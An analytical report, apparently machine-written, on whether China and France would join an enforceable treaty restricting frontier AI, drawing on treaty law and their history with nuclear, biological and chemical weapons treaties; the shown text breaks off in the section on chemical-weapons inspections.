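# Whether China and France would sign an enforceable treaty restricting frontier AI

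## What an AI treaty would restrict and what makes a treaty enforceable

Under an international treaty on frontier AI, governments would accept legal limits on developing the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and on the work that produces the next ones. No such treaty exists. Proposals range from a cap on the size of any single training project to a freeze, which would stop development at or near its present level for every party. Supporters cite risks that cross borders, such as humans losing control of very capable systems or AI making weapons of mass destruction easier to build. Opponents cite the economic and scientific gains that slower development would prevent or delay.

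US companies build the most capable AI systems, but much of the doubt about whether such a treaty could work concerns other countries. China is the closest rival to the United States. France is a far smaller player in AI but has unusual diplomatic weight. Either could refuse to join, or join and then cheat. Since the US president rejected international regulation of AI in November 2026, there is also doubt about whether the United States would join.

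### What a treaty could limit

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers. Developers set these numbers through training, in which the model makes predictions about enormous quantities of text and other data, and software adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch to reduce errors. Training requires specialised chips, data, algorithms (the methods that determine how the model is structured and how its numbers are adjusted), and people with the skill to combine them.

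Of the main inputs to AI development (chips, data, algorithms and researchers), chips are the easiest for a government to control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips through their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow and partly because a developer can spread one training run over many buildings. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and researchers carry much of their expertise in their heads.

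The computation in a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, times the duration in seconds. In an invented example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed, would together perform about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day. A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation used to train one model. Under a cap of 10²⁵ operations, this run would have to stop on the 29th day.

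A cap on computation slows AI development without stopping it. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would keep improving models even if the cap were below the amounts developers commonly use. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of ability, developers under a fixed cap can build models that previously required twice as much computation. Scher and Thiergart count this among the core difficulties of any such regime, along with distributed training, in which many modest sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each jointly carry out one large run. To freeze capabilities, a treaty would therefore have to lower its cap over time or restrict the research itself.

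Limits on research would close that gap, but they are hard to police because an experiment with a new training method may need few chips and look like ordinary computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which excludes smaller projects such as a small experiment on a better algorithm.

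Governments could also limit chip stocks, for instance by requiring each party to declare its AI chips and keep them in known data centres where inspectors can count them. Or they could leave training alone and regulate deployment, when a developer puts a finished model to use. Baker and colleagues give the example of requiring developers to test how far a new model widens access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing it on a large scale. A deployment rule burdens developers less than a freeze does, but the trained model already exists, so anyone who steals or secretly runs a copy escapes the rule.

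### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Most of the general rules on treaties are in the 1969 Vienna Convention, whose text Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office published as *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980). How the United States, China and France have dealt with the Convention illustrates nearly every step by which a state accepts or declines a treaty.

Signing a treaty is usually the first step toward joining it and is often not binding. If a treaty requires ratification, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges a signatory only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States signed the Convention in April 1970, and in October 1971 the State Department asked the president to send it to the Senate for consent, according to the U.S. Senate's *Vienna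 Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971). The Senate never consented. In mid-2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties* still listed the United States as having signed but not ratified.

Ratification is the act by which a signatory accepts a treaty as binding. A state that did not sign can do the same through accession, as China did with the Vienna Convention in September 1997. Neither has full effect until the treaty enters into force and binds the states that have accepted it. The Vienna Convention required 35 ratifications or accessions and did not enter into force until January 1980. If a treaty does not specify how it enters into force, Article 24 of the convention requires every state that negotiated it to accept it first. If an AI treaty requires ratification by both the United States and China, either can keep it from entering into force, but a treaty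 that requires neither may bind only countries that have no frontier AI to restrict.

A state may join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that excludes or modifies some provision for that state alone. The treaty can prohibit reservations, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties rules out any that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The United Nations' official record of the Convention's parties and their terms, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, shows that China joined with a reservation to Article 66, which lets one party take certain disputes to the International Court of Justice and others to a conciliation commission. An AI treaty among a handful of states would probably face stricter rules than usual. Under Article 20, a reservation needs acceptance by every party if few states negotiated the treaty and each consented only on the condition that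 the whole treaty would apply to all.

France is not on the list. In September 2000, Luxembourg's Chamber of Deputies explained that France had not signed and did not intend to accede, because it found the idea of peremptory norms (rules that no treaty may override) too imprecise.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties can be used to judge a future AI treaty even though only one of the three countries has joined it. Aust (2006) writes in the encyclopedia article *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969)* that governments and courts invariably rely on the Convention's rules even when the states concerned are not parties. They assume, usually without saying so, that the rules reflect customary law, which binds states through general practice. In 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice applied the articles on breach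 and changed circumstances to a treaty older than the Convention's entry into force for either country. The US State Department also regards many of the provisions as customary law, according to a statement reproduced in the American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), a guide for judges.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is weak on dispute settlement. China has a reservation to Article 66, which sets out the settlement procedures, and France and the United States are not parties, so none of the three has accepted those procedures through the Convention. Even the conciliation commission that the article provides for can only make recommendations. If negotiators wanted a court or tribunal to rule on disputes under an AI treaty, they would have to create or name one in the treaty itself.

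### Leaving a treaty, and what a breach allows

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent (Article 34). A treaty is void if it was obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the United Nations Charter (Article 52). Article 52 does not mention trade restrictions or withheld technology.

For a state that has joined, four articles in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office text govern exit and breach.

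| Article | What it permits | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | Withdrawal or termination | As the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all parties consent |
| 56 | Withdrawal from a treaty with no exit clause | Only if the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies it; at least twelve months' notice |
| 60 | Suspension or termination after another party's material breach | The breach must be a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose |
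| 62 | Withdrawal or termination after a fundamental change of circumstances | The parties did not foresee the change; the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent; the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed |

Article 54 defers to the treaty's own terms, so negotiators would argue mostly about the exit clause. Many arms-control treaties let a party leave if it declares that extraordinary events have made staying untenable. Finke recommends such a clause for AI, with four months' notice because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. Parties would therefore have time to react if an outsider started building one. This notice period is short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites.

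Finke also suggests that a fundamental change under Article 62 might include a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties have. But Article 62 covers only changes the parties did not foresee. Anyone negotiating a limit on AI would discuss this possibility, so a government could hardly claim later that it was unforeseen. A government worried about outsiders would be wiser to write this case into the exit clause than to rely on Article 62.

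Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is a limited enforcement tool, because it only lets parties suspend or end a treaty after a material breach. If the treaty has many parties, the others can do either by unanimous agreement, for the offender alone or for everyone. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. If the treaty is one in which a material breach by one party radically changes every party's position, any other party can suspend it for itself. A freeze on frontier AI fits this last rule well, because each party holds back on the understanding that the others do too.

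But all of these only permit parties to stop keeping the treaty, and none penalizes the violator. If one party breaks a freeze and the others invoke Article 60, they too may lawfully resume development, which is the outcome the freeze was meant to prevent. This would not punish a violator who wanted the treaty to collapse. Article 60 lets a treaty set its own consequences for a breach, and any ambitious AI treaty would need to do so.

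### From detection to response

People who ask whether a treaty is enforceable are often asking about four things. Participation is whether a state has joined, and compliance is whether a member keeps the rules. Verification is how other states find out whether a member is complying. Enforcement is what they do about a violation, or about a state that stays outside the treaty. Scher and Thiergart define verification as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, and they deliberately leave enforcement out of their study.

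Suppose state A has ratified a treaty that caps training runs at 10²⁵ operations and state B has not. Each secretly trains a model on 10,000 undeclared chips with the speeds given earlier. State B breaks no rule, so others can only object that it never joined. State A breaches the treaty on day 29, when its run passes the cap, even if nobody outside the country ever finds out.

On day 60, inspectors compare a chip maker's sales with A's declarations, find 10,000 chips unaccounted for, and ask to visit a site. On day 75, A refuses the visit. The inspectors have no proof that A exceeded the cap, but Baker and colleagues observe that parties could presume a real violation from a refusal to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and could define the refusal itself as a procedural violation.

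The inspectors have now finished their work, and the other governments must decide how to respond. They can condemn A, cut off its supply of chips, or go to the United Nations Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any action. They can also suspend the treaty, but Article 65 requires them to notify A and wait at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. If they wait three months, it will be day 165, and A's chips will have performed about 5.7 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly six times the cap. The other parties would surely plead urgency, but A may still finish its model, even though the treaty in this example has a clear rule and good verification.

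Poor verification can keep countries from joining a treaty at all, because, as Baker and colleagues argue, states may be unwilling to limit their own AI if they cannot trust that rivals are doing the same. But even good verification does not punish violators. Finke considers a favourable scenario in which the parties hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt a violator by withholding them, but plans for the harsher case in which no such system exists. Great powers would then face only minor material consequences for a violation and would comply mainly to protect their reputations, which is a weak restraint on a government that believes a violation would bring a decisive advantage. The alternative is a self-enforcing treaty, one that each party does better to keep than to leave, even with no higher authority to compel it.

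### The distance between the United States, China and France

How much a late response matters depends on how close the competitors are. Finke, relying on a 2026 estimate by Emberson, puts American models around seven months ahead of those from China, the next closest country. That estimate is uncertain because the gap varies with the choice of tests, and companies may hold back their best models. French models are further behind than China's on this ranking. They include those of Mistral AI, the Paris company that is Europe's leading developer of large models.

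If the United States joined a freeze without China, Chinese developers working at their current pace would catch up with the frozen American models in roughly seven months. Under Article 56, an American withdrawal could not take effect for twelve months. The four-month notice period that Finke recommends would let the United States leave in time, but only if it noticed China's progress early and decided quickly. Any American government would therefore find a freeze without China very hard to accept. China, in turn, would be unlikely to stop while an unrestrained United States was ahead. It would also worry that a freeze would make the leader's advantage permanent, which critics call the lock-in objection.

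A freeze could probably survive for some time without France, which is a middle power, a state with real economic and diplomatic weight but without the most capable AI systems. France still matters for other reasons. It has long experience of arms control as a nuclear-armed state, and its permanent seat on the Security Council lets it veto any punishment the Council might impose. It also belongs to the European Union, whose law already applies to AI developers. Its AI company Mistral could become a serious competitor if stronger rivals had to stop advancing.

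Finke assumes a treaty signed by China and every NATO member, and therefore by France. There is a small reason to doubt that France would sign, because it stayed out of the Vienna Convention over a point of legal principle, while Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom all joined.

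## How China and France came to join the nuclear treaties

The nuclear treaties are the closest precedent for a treaty on frontier AI. China and France started well behind the United States in nuclear weapons, refused to join the nuclear treaties of the 1960s, and later joined some of them. But the treaties differ greatly in what they require of a country that already has nuclear weapons.

| Treaty | What a nuclear-armed member gives up | China | France |
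|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Test explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | Never joined | Never joined |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT (1968) | Helping other countries to get nuclear weapons | Acceded in 1992 | Acceded in 1992 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, or CTBT (1996) | All nuclear test explosions | Signed in 1996, has not ratified | Signed in 1996, ratified in 1998 |

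The NPT hardly limits China's and France's own weapons. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which covers the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. These five must not help others acquire the bomb and must negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. All other members must renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). An AI freeze would be closer to the test bans than to the NPT, because every party would have to stop something it was doing.

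### Two refusals in 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union concluded the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 25 July 1963. It allowed underground tests, and all three countries continued them. France had exploded its first bomb in February 1960, but China did not explode one until October 1964.

Beijing responded within a week. The CIA (1963) noted in a survey of communist propaganda that China called the treaty a nuclear fraud and accused Moscow of betraying the socialist countries. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* proposed instead that every country renounce nuclear weapons and destroy its stocks. As first steps, governments would dismantle their foreign bases, create nuclear-free zones in four regions, stop all trade in nuclear weapons and end all tests, including underground ones. Premier Zhou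 Enlai sent this proposal to the world's heads of government in a letter, which Peking Review (1963) printed.

The proposal had no chance of success because the United States would have had to give up its arsenal and its bases abroad, while China had no weapons to give up yet. On the day of its first nuclear test, 16 October 1964, the Chinese government made an early form of the lock-in objection, arguing in *The Atomic Bomb* (1964) that the Moscow treaty was an attempt to consolidate the monopoly of three nuclear powers and "tie the hands of all peace-loving countries".

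An American approach in 1966 suggests that China's stated reasons for rejecting the test ban may not have been its main ones. Since its first test, China had promised never to use nuclear weapons first and had asked the other nuclear powers for a pledge not to use theirs. According to the party newspaper, the People's Daily, an American ambassador then asked whether China would consider a mutual no-first-use agreement in connection with the test ban. The N.Z. Press Association's *Limited Test Ban* reported that the newspaper called this a fraud to lure China into the treaty, and that China ruled out joining under any circumstance. This account comes only from the Chinese side, and the ambassador asked a question rather than making a firm offer. Still, the refusal fits a government that needed more atmospheric tests, and China exploded its first hydrogen bomb a year later.

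France had similar reasons. President Charles de Gaulle said at a press conference in late July 1963 that the treaty had little practical importance, because it left the American and Soviet arsenals in place, and that it would not stop France from arming itself. The negotiators had expected this. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to drop France from the list of original signatories once the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, accepted that it was important for France to join later.

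French planners knew their nuclear force was far from finished. The historian Jonathan Hunt, in the Wilson Center's *A project that, in its letter if not its spirit*, describes a Foreign Ministry analysis written two weeks after the first French test. The analyst expected France to need another eight to ten years to build missiles able to reach Moscow, and more than a decade to match the superpowers' thermonuclear weapons. A ban on atmospheric tests in 1963 would have come while France was still doing this work.

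France moved its tests underground by 1975, and China held its last atmospheric test in 1980. Both countries ended up doing what the 1963 treaty requires without joining it.

### The NPT and a promise from outside

France had a seat at the Geneva talks that produced the NPT, but left it empty. De Gaulle thought only nuclear powers should negotiate about nuclear weapons, and eight of the delegations came from neutral and non-aligned countries. French officials still followed the drafts closely. In papers Hunt describes for the Wilson Center, Foreign Ministry lawyers objected in 1968 that the treaty and its accompanying Security Council resolution favoured non-nuclear countries that signed over those that did not, and could give the nuclear powers a pretext for preventive war. A memorandum to French embassies said the treaty would also "consolidate nuclear monopolies" and "legalize discrimination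 between States".

In private, officials also saw that France could gain from the NPT. Francis Perrin, the High Commissioner of the French atomic energy commission, wrote in 1967 that the internal opposition to the treaty was largely an after-the-fact justification of France's own decision to build a bomb. He worried more about a West German bomb, which would end France's dominant position among its European partners. He advised France not to sign, but to promise publicly that it would not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help anyone make them. France abstained when the accompanying resolution came before the Security Council, although it was the only state in a position to veto it and perhaps stop the whole project.

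On 12 June 1968 the French delegate, Armand Bérard, told the United Nations General Assembly that France would not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the real issue was nuclear disarmament, but that it would behave exactly like the states that did. This served France well, because West Germany signed in 1969 and ratified in 1975, which gave France the restraint it most wanted without binding France itself.

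The promise left open which nuclear exports France would allow. France was a founding member of the London Club, now the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries set up after India's 1974 nuclear test to agree on common rules for nuclear sales. France therefore helped write export rules that supported a treaty it had not joined. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères* (Cabanel, 1992), a senator's report to the French Senate on the bill to join the NPT, gives the fullest account of French policy in these years. In 1976, after controversy over planned sales to South Africa and Pakistan, France created a council under the president to oversee nuclear exports. But it rejected the rule favoured by the United States, that buyers must open all their nuclear sites to inspection and not only those with imported equipment. French officials feared that buyers who could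 not accept this rule would turn to one another, or to China, and escape control altogether.

China made no comparable promise. On 21 June 1968, nine days after Bérard's speech, Peking Review (1968) published a commentary whose title called the treaty a "nuclear fraud" by the two superpowers. Sha Zukang, later China's chief arms-control negotiator, told Heilmann (2016), in *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang*, that China saw no reason to join the NPT because other governments had negotiated it before the People's Republic had a seat at the United Nations. In the early 1980s American officials concluded that China was helping Pakistan to design a bomb.

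The treaty went ahead without either country. It entered into force in 1970, once the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty others had ratified it, and membership grew from 97 states at the end of 1975 to 141 at the end of 1990, according to VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019* (2020).

A government could conceivably promise to respect an AI freeze without joining it, as France did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, but the promise would be much harder to keep. France gave up little, because it did not want other countries to have the bomb anyway. A government that made the same promise about AI would have to hold back its own companies.

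### Why both joined in 1992

President François Mitterrand announced on 3 June 1991 that France would join the NPT. In August, Premier Li Peng told the visiting Japanese prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, that China had decided to do the same "in principle". China acceded in March 1992 and France in August 1992.

The NPT puts no limit on the Chinese or French arsenals, and both countries carried out further nuclear tests after joining, so completed arsenals do not explain well why they joined. Cabanel told the French Senate that accession would have a fairly limited effect because France already applied the treaty's principles at home, and called it an essentially political gesture.

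The NPT's recognition of China and France as nuclear-weapon states helps explain why they had to give up little to join. It is a weaker explanation of why they joined in 1992, because the treaty had offered them that status since 1968. By 1992, however, the treaty's first 25 years were about to run out, and its members would decide in 1995 whether to extend it. France had already sent an observer to the treaty's review conference in August 1990, which Cabanel took as a sign that France wanted a larger part in these debates.

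Iraq matters more for France than for China. Mitterrand presented accession as part of an arms-control plan after the Gulf War, days after President George H. W. Bush had published a plan for the Middle East. But IAEA inspectors uncovered the scale of Iraq's secret uranium enrichment only in late June and July, after Mitterrand had spoken, so the discoveries can't have caused the decision to join. Their timing fits much better with another change, which was bigger in practice than the accession itself. At the London summit in July, France accepted the rule on inspecting all of a buyer's sites, and it put the rule into effect in September. French exporters could then sign no new contracts for sensitive nuclear goods with India, Pakistan, Israel, Algeria or Cuba except, case by case, for the safety of existing plants.

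Reputation is a strong candidate for China's motive. Beijing was trying to repair its standing after the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, and Japanese Prime Minister Toshiki Kaifu was the first leader of a large industrial democracy to visit since then. After the French announcement, China was also the only one of the five acknowledged nuclear powers that had not agreed to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*. Tiananmen may have sped up China's decision, but China was already accepting nuclear commitments before then. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *In the Nuclear Field* lists the protocols to a South Pacific nuclear-free zone, which China ratified in 1988, an inspection agreement with the IAEA that it signed the same year, and a convention on protecting nuclear material that it joined in February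 1989.

Sha traces the change to Deng Xiaoping's opening to the world and to the end of the Cold War. He told Heilmann that the superpowers were finally agreeing on cuts and that China, as a big country, had to show some willingness. The dates support his account. On 31 July 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union signed START, which required them to cut their strategic arsenals by about a third, and Li made his announcement within weeks. However, Sha was speaking 25 years later and got the year of accession wrong.

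There is less evidence that American pressure led China to join. In 1991 Congress was debating whether to attach conditions, including some on weapons exports, to China's trade privileges, and French senators were worried about a reactor that China had sold to Algeria. This gave Beijing a reason to look cooperative, but it is unclear whether that was decisive.

Neither country faced much risk of punishment if it joined and later broke the rules. Cabanel complained that the NPT contains no real penalties. The IAEA can only raise the alarm, and a member can acquire what it needs for a bomb and then leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and now has the bomb, although, as Finke notes, the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

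After joining the treaty, China nearly broke with the other four nuclear powers over how long to extend it. The 1995 extension conference could renew the treaty for 25 years, for several such periods, or indefinitely, and the other four wanted an indefinite extension. Sha says that his government switched to a single 25-year extension just before the conference, and that he got the decision reversed after the delegation had reached New York. He argued that almost 100 states, many of them developing countries friendly to China, were already sponsoring an indefinite extension, which was more than the simple majority it needed. He also warned that a fixed end date would invite countries to prepare bombs for the day the treaty lapsed. Sha's account gives him much of the credit, but if he is right about which arguments worked, poorer countries without nuclear weapons had more influence on Beijing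 than their power would suggest.

### The last tests

Countries without nuclear weapons wanted a ban on all nuclear tests in return for extending the NPT. Mexico and others had demanded one at the 1990 review conference, and the 1995 conference set 1996 as the target for concluding a test ban treaty.

By then, several nuclear powers had stopped testing. The Soviet Union declared a moratorium in October 1991, and France, the United States and Britain followed in 1992, according to the French atomic energy commission (CEA, 2026). Mitterrand's decision alarmed the Senate committee that was considering the NPT. Cabanel doubted that the moratorium was compatible with nuclear deterrence and pressed for the money to replace explosions with computer simulations. Scientists can trust a simulation of what happens inside a warhead only if they can check it against measurements from real explosions.

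President Jacques Chirac followed this logic in June 1995, a month after the NPT's indefinite extension. He announced a final series of up to eight tests, after which France would sign a complete test ban. The stated aims were to certify a new warhead, check the reliability of existing ones and collect data for simulation. France carried out six tests in the Pacific between September 1995 and January 1996, despite worldwide protests, and then closed its test site.

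China never joined the moratorium. It tested four days after the NPT extension and again in August 1995, when the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Spokesman of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1995) defended its tests as "extremely limited in number". It tested on 8 June 1996 while stating its support for a ban. It tested once more on 29 July, as announced in the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996), and began its own moratorium the next day. According to Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing*, Beijing said it stopped because non-nuclear countries had demanded it and because, after more than thirty years of effort, China had an effective nuclear force for self-defence.

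The CTBT opened for signature in New York on 24 September 1996, and China and France both signed that day. The Chinese Foreign Ministry notes that China was the second country to sign, after the United States.

The explanation that failed for the NPT fits the test ban well. Both governments helped negotiate a ban that would restrict their own programmes, completed the tests they thought they needed, and signed within months. But outside pressure also mattered, because without the deadline that non-nuclear countries had won in 1995, either government might have found reasons for another series of tests.

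France ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in April 1998, together with Britain. China has not. One likely reason is that the United States has not ratified it either. The Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, and Beijing has little to gain by going first. China also has far less data for checking the simulations that replace testing, having carried out about 45 tests, compared with about 210 for France and more than 1,000 for the United States.

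### A ban that is not yet in force

The CTBT will not enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. The negotiators wanted to include every country that might be able to build a bomb, but this gave each of the 44 a veto. After thirty years, nine ratifications are still missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, China, the United States, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

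Much of the treaty's monitoring system already operates, although the treaty has not taken effect. The signatories set up a preparatory organisation in Vienna in 1996 and pay for its work. It runs a worldwide monitoring network, for which more than 300 facilities are planned and most are complete. Seismic stations detect underground explosions, underwater microphones and low-frequency sound detectors pick up explosions in the sea and the air, and other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. A data centre in Vienna collects the measurements and shares them with all signatories. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

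The organisation can't send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force, so a very small explosion could lead to a lasting dispute.

The NPT's entry-into-force rule looks like a better model for an AI treaty than the CTBT's. It required ratification by a few indispensable states and a modest number of others, and the treaty was already in force when China and France joined two decades later. The CTBT shows that governments can build and pay for verification before a treaty is in force, but its technology is harder to copy for AI. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, while a training run can look like any other work in a data centre.

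### Limits on numbers, up to late 2026

A test ban makes it harder to develop new warhead designs, but a country can still build the designs it has already tested. Sha told Heilmann that the plan in the 1990s was for the CTBT to restrict the quality of nuclear weapons and for a second treaty, ending the production of nuclear material for bombs, to restrict their quantity. Governments never concluded the second treaty.

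China has used that freedom. It now has more than 600 warheads, while estimates for the United States and Russia exceed 5,000 each, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. Beijing refuses to negotiate numerical limits while this gap exists, but it still calls for the abolition of all nuclear weapons, as it did in 1963. The Chinese Foreign Ministry repeated this position in April 2026. The two positions are consistent, because abolition would require the larger powers to give up the most weapons, while an intermediate limit might stop China while it is still building.

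France held much the same position for years. Mitterrand told the United Nations in 1983 that France would join strategic disarmament only if the superpowers closed much of the gap between their arsenals and everyone else's, stopped competing in defences against missiles and submarines, and corrected the imbalance of conventional forces in Europe. He repeated the main conditions in 1991, in the plan that announced France would join the NPT. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron moved further from limits, announcing that France would increase its number of warheads and stop publishing the total.

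New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. President Trump has called for a new agreement that includes China. On 19 November he met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, at the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Their declaration, published in full in Russian in Interfax's *Текст* (2026), has four short points, and only the last concerns nuclear weapons. In it, the leaders affirm that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should start one, and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

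Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reported that they set no deadline, no format for talks and no goal of a new treaty. China gave up nothing in Shenzhen. In another of the four points, which criticised the International Criminal Court, the three leaders called the principle of state consent fundamental. That is a bad sign for any AI treaty that would need to be enforced against a country that has not joined.

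### What "enough" would mean for AI

The end of nuclear testing suggests that holdouts join a restriction once they have what they want. This claim can be tested only if there are signs, other than joining, that a government has what it wants. There were such signs before the CTBT. French senators were asking for a simulation programme four years before France signed, and Beijing declared its nuclear force effective two months before it signed. Applying the idea to AI would require naming a sign that outsiders could observe before China or France agreed to a freeze.

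A country gains little from more nuclear warheads once it has roughly enough that those surviving an attack could destroy the attacker's cities, and the enemy's additional warheads do not make its own less destructive. Frontier AI has no similar point at present beyond which a better model adds little. A model that finds flaws in software is worth much less once a rival has a better one that finds and repairs them first. Companies also compete to sell their models, so last year's best model can lose its customers even though it works as well as ever.

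China might feel that it has enough AI capability once it catches up with the United States, but that target moves as long as American developers keep working, and China might then prefer to overtake. A domestic supply of advanced chips is a more definite goal. Much as simulation did for France, it would let China maintain what it has under a freeze and resume quickly if the freeze collapsed. Outsiders could also roughly gauge the supply from China's factories and their output. But if a domestic chip supply is China's condition for signing, it has a reason to delay a treaty for years. France has little prospect of catching up or making its own advanced chips, so guaranteed access to other countries' best models might matter more to it. Access is the only one of these goals that the treaty itself could provide quickly.

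France and China both used the months before the test ban to finish their testing. A few more underground explosions in 1995 and 1996 changed little, but a rush of large training runs before an AI treaty took effect could produce the very systems the treaty was meant to prevent. Finke describes the same problem at the end of an agreement, when developers who expect a limit to lapse use the remaining time to prepare. Negotiators could ask for a moratorium from the first day of talks, but the precedent is discouraging, since France interrupted its moratorium for its final series of tests and China declared one only after its last test.

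Even for nuclear weapons, the stopping point did not last. China's nuclear force has grown severalfold since 1996, when China called it effective. China agreed to give up testing, which it thought it could do without, but kept the freedom to build more weapons. If it treated AI the same way, it might accept a compute cap once its developers had learned to make progress with less computation, but refuse limits on the research that made this possible.

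There is also no agreement on when a freeze should end. Finke surveyed nuclear, biological, naval and environmental agreements and found none that set conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. For AI he suggests a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. But governments may disagree with its experts about which risks matter and how much risk to accept. A follower that signed would be agreeing to stay behind the leader without knowing for how long. Neither China nor France had to accept anything like that in 1996, because both had already finished the tests they wanted.

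## Inspection and punishment under the chemical and biological weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 are closer to an AI freeze than the Non-Proliferation Treaty is, because each bans a whole class of weapons for every member, with no exception for great powers. China and France belong to both. The treaties differ mainly in verification, since only the chemical treaty has a permanent corps of inspectors.

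### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult the suspect or complain to the United Nations Security Council, which may investigate.

France refused to sign the Biological Weapons Convention because nobody could check whether members were complying. In June 1972 its parliament banned biological weapons at home instead, much as France had promised in 1968 to behave like a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China also stayed out. Both joined in 1984, France in September and China in November, although the convention still had no inspections. China said in its accession statement that the convention lacked effective verification and forceful sanctions, and that it hoped members would fix this later.

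The treaty had not improved by 1984, so France and China probably joined because membership required little of them. France already had its own ban, and neither country had to admit inspectors. The lack of inspections had kept France out in 1972, but now it made joining easier. China was also entering one international body after another, and had joined the IAEA that January. Both countries were taking part in talks on a chemical weapons treaty, where it would have been awkward to remain outside the biological one.

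After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union secretly made its biological weapons programme much larger, partly inside Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian laboratories and factories. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the real cause and accused Moscow in 1980, but the Soviet Union would have vetoed a complaint to the Security Council. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. No member has used the treaty's withdrawal clause, as Finke notes, and a government that can cheat undetected has little reason to withdraw.

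The US government similarly alleges that two Chinese facilities made biological weapons until 1987, three years after China joined the treaty. China denies ever having had such a programme, and the treaty gives neither side a way to settle the matter.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections in the 1990s. Experts began studying possible methods in 1991, and in 1995 negotiators began drafting a protocol with declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch violators and would expose American biodefence work and trade secrets. American drug makers had also worried about their trade secrets. France and the rest of the European Union supported the protocol.

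Talks resumed much later, in a working group that has been discussing compliance and verification, among other subjects. In August 2026 the group had five negotiating days left to finish its report, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The treaty's members will consider the group's recommendations in 2027.

### Declarations and routine inspections

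The Chemical Weapons Convention bans possession of chemical weapons as well as their use, and requires members to destroy their stocks and weapons factories under inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) employs the inspectors. All members meet in its Conference, and 41 of them sit on an Executive Council that handles problems between meetings.

A new member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must first declare its weapons, its former weapons plants and the relevant parts of its civilian industry. At the end of 1999 almost a third of these initial declarations were still missing, according to *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019), by a chemist who advised the negotiators and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years. Even the United States was late with its industry declaration. The OPCW avoided the word "non-compliance"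 in such cases and offered legal and technical help, because most of these members were willing to comply but lacked the necessary staff or laws.

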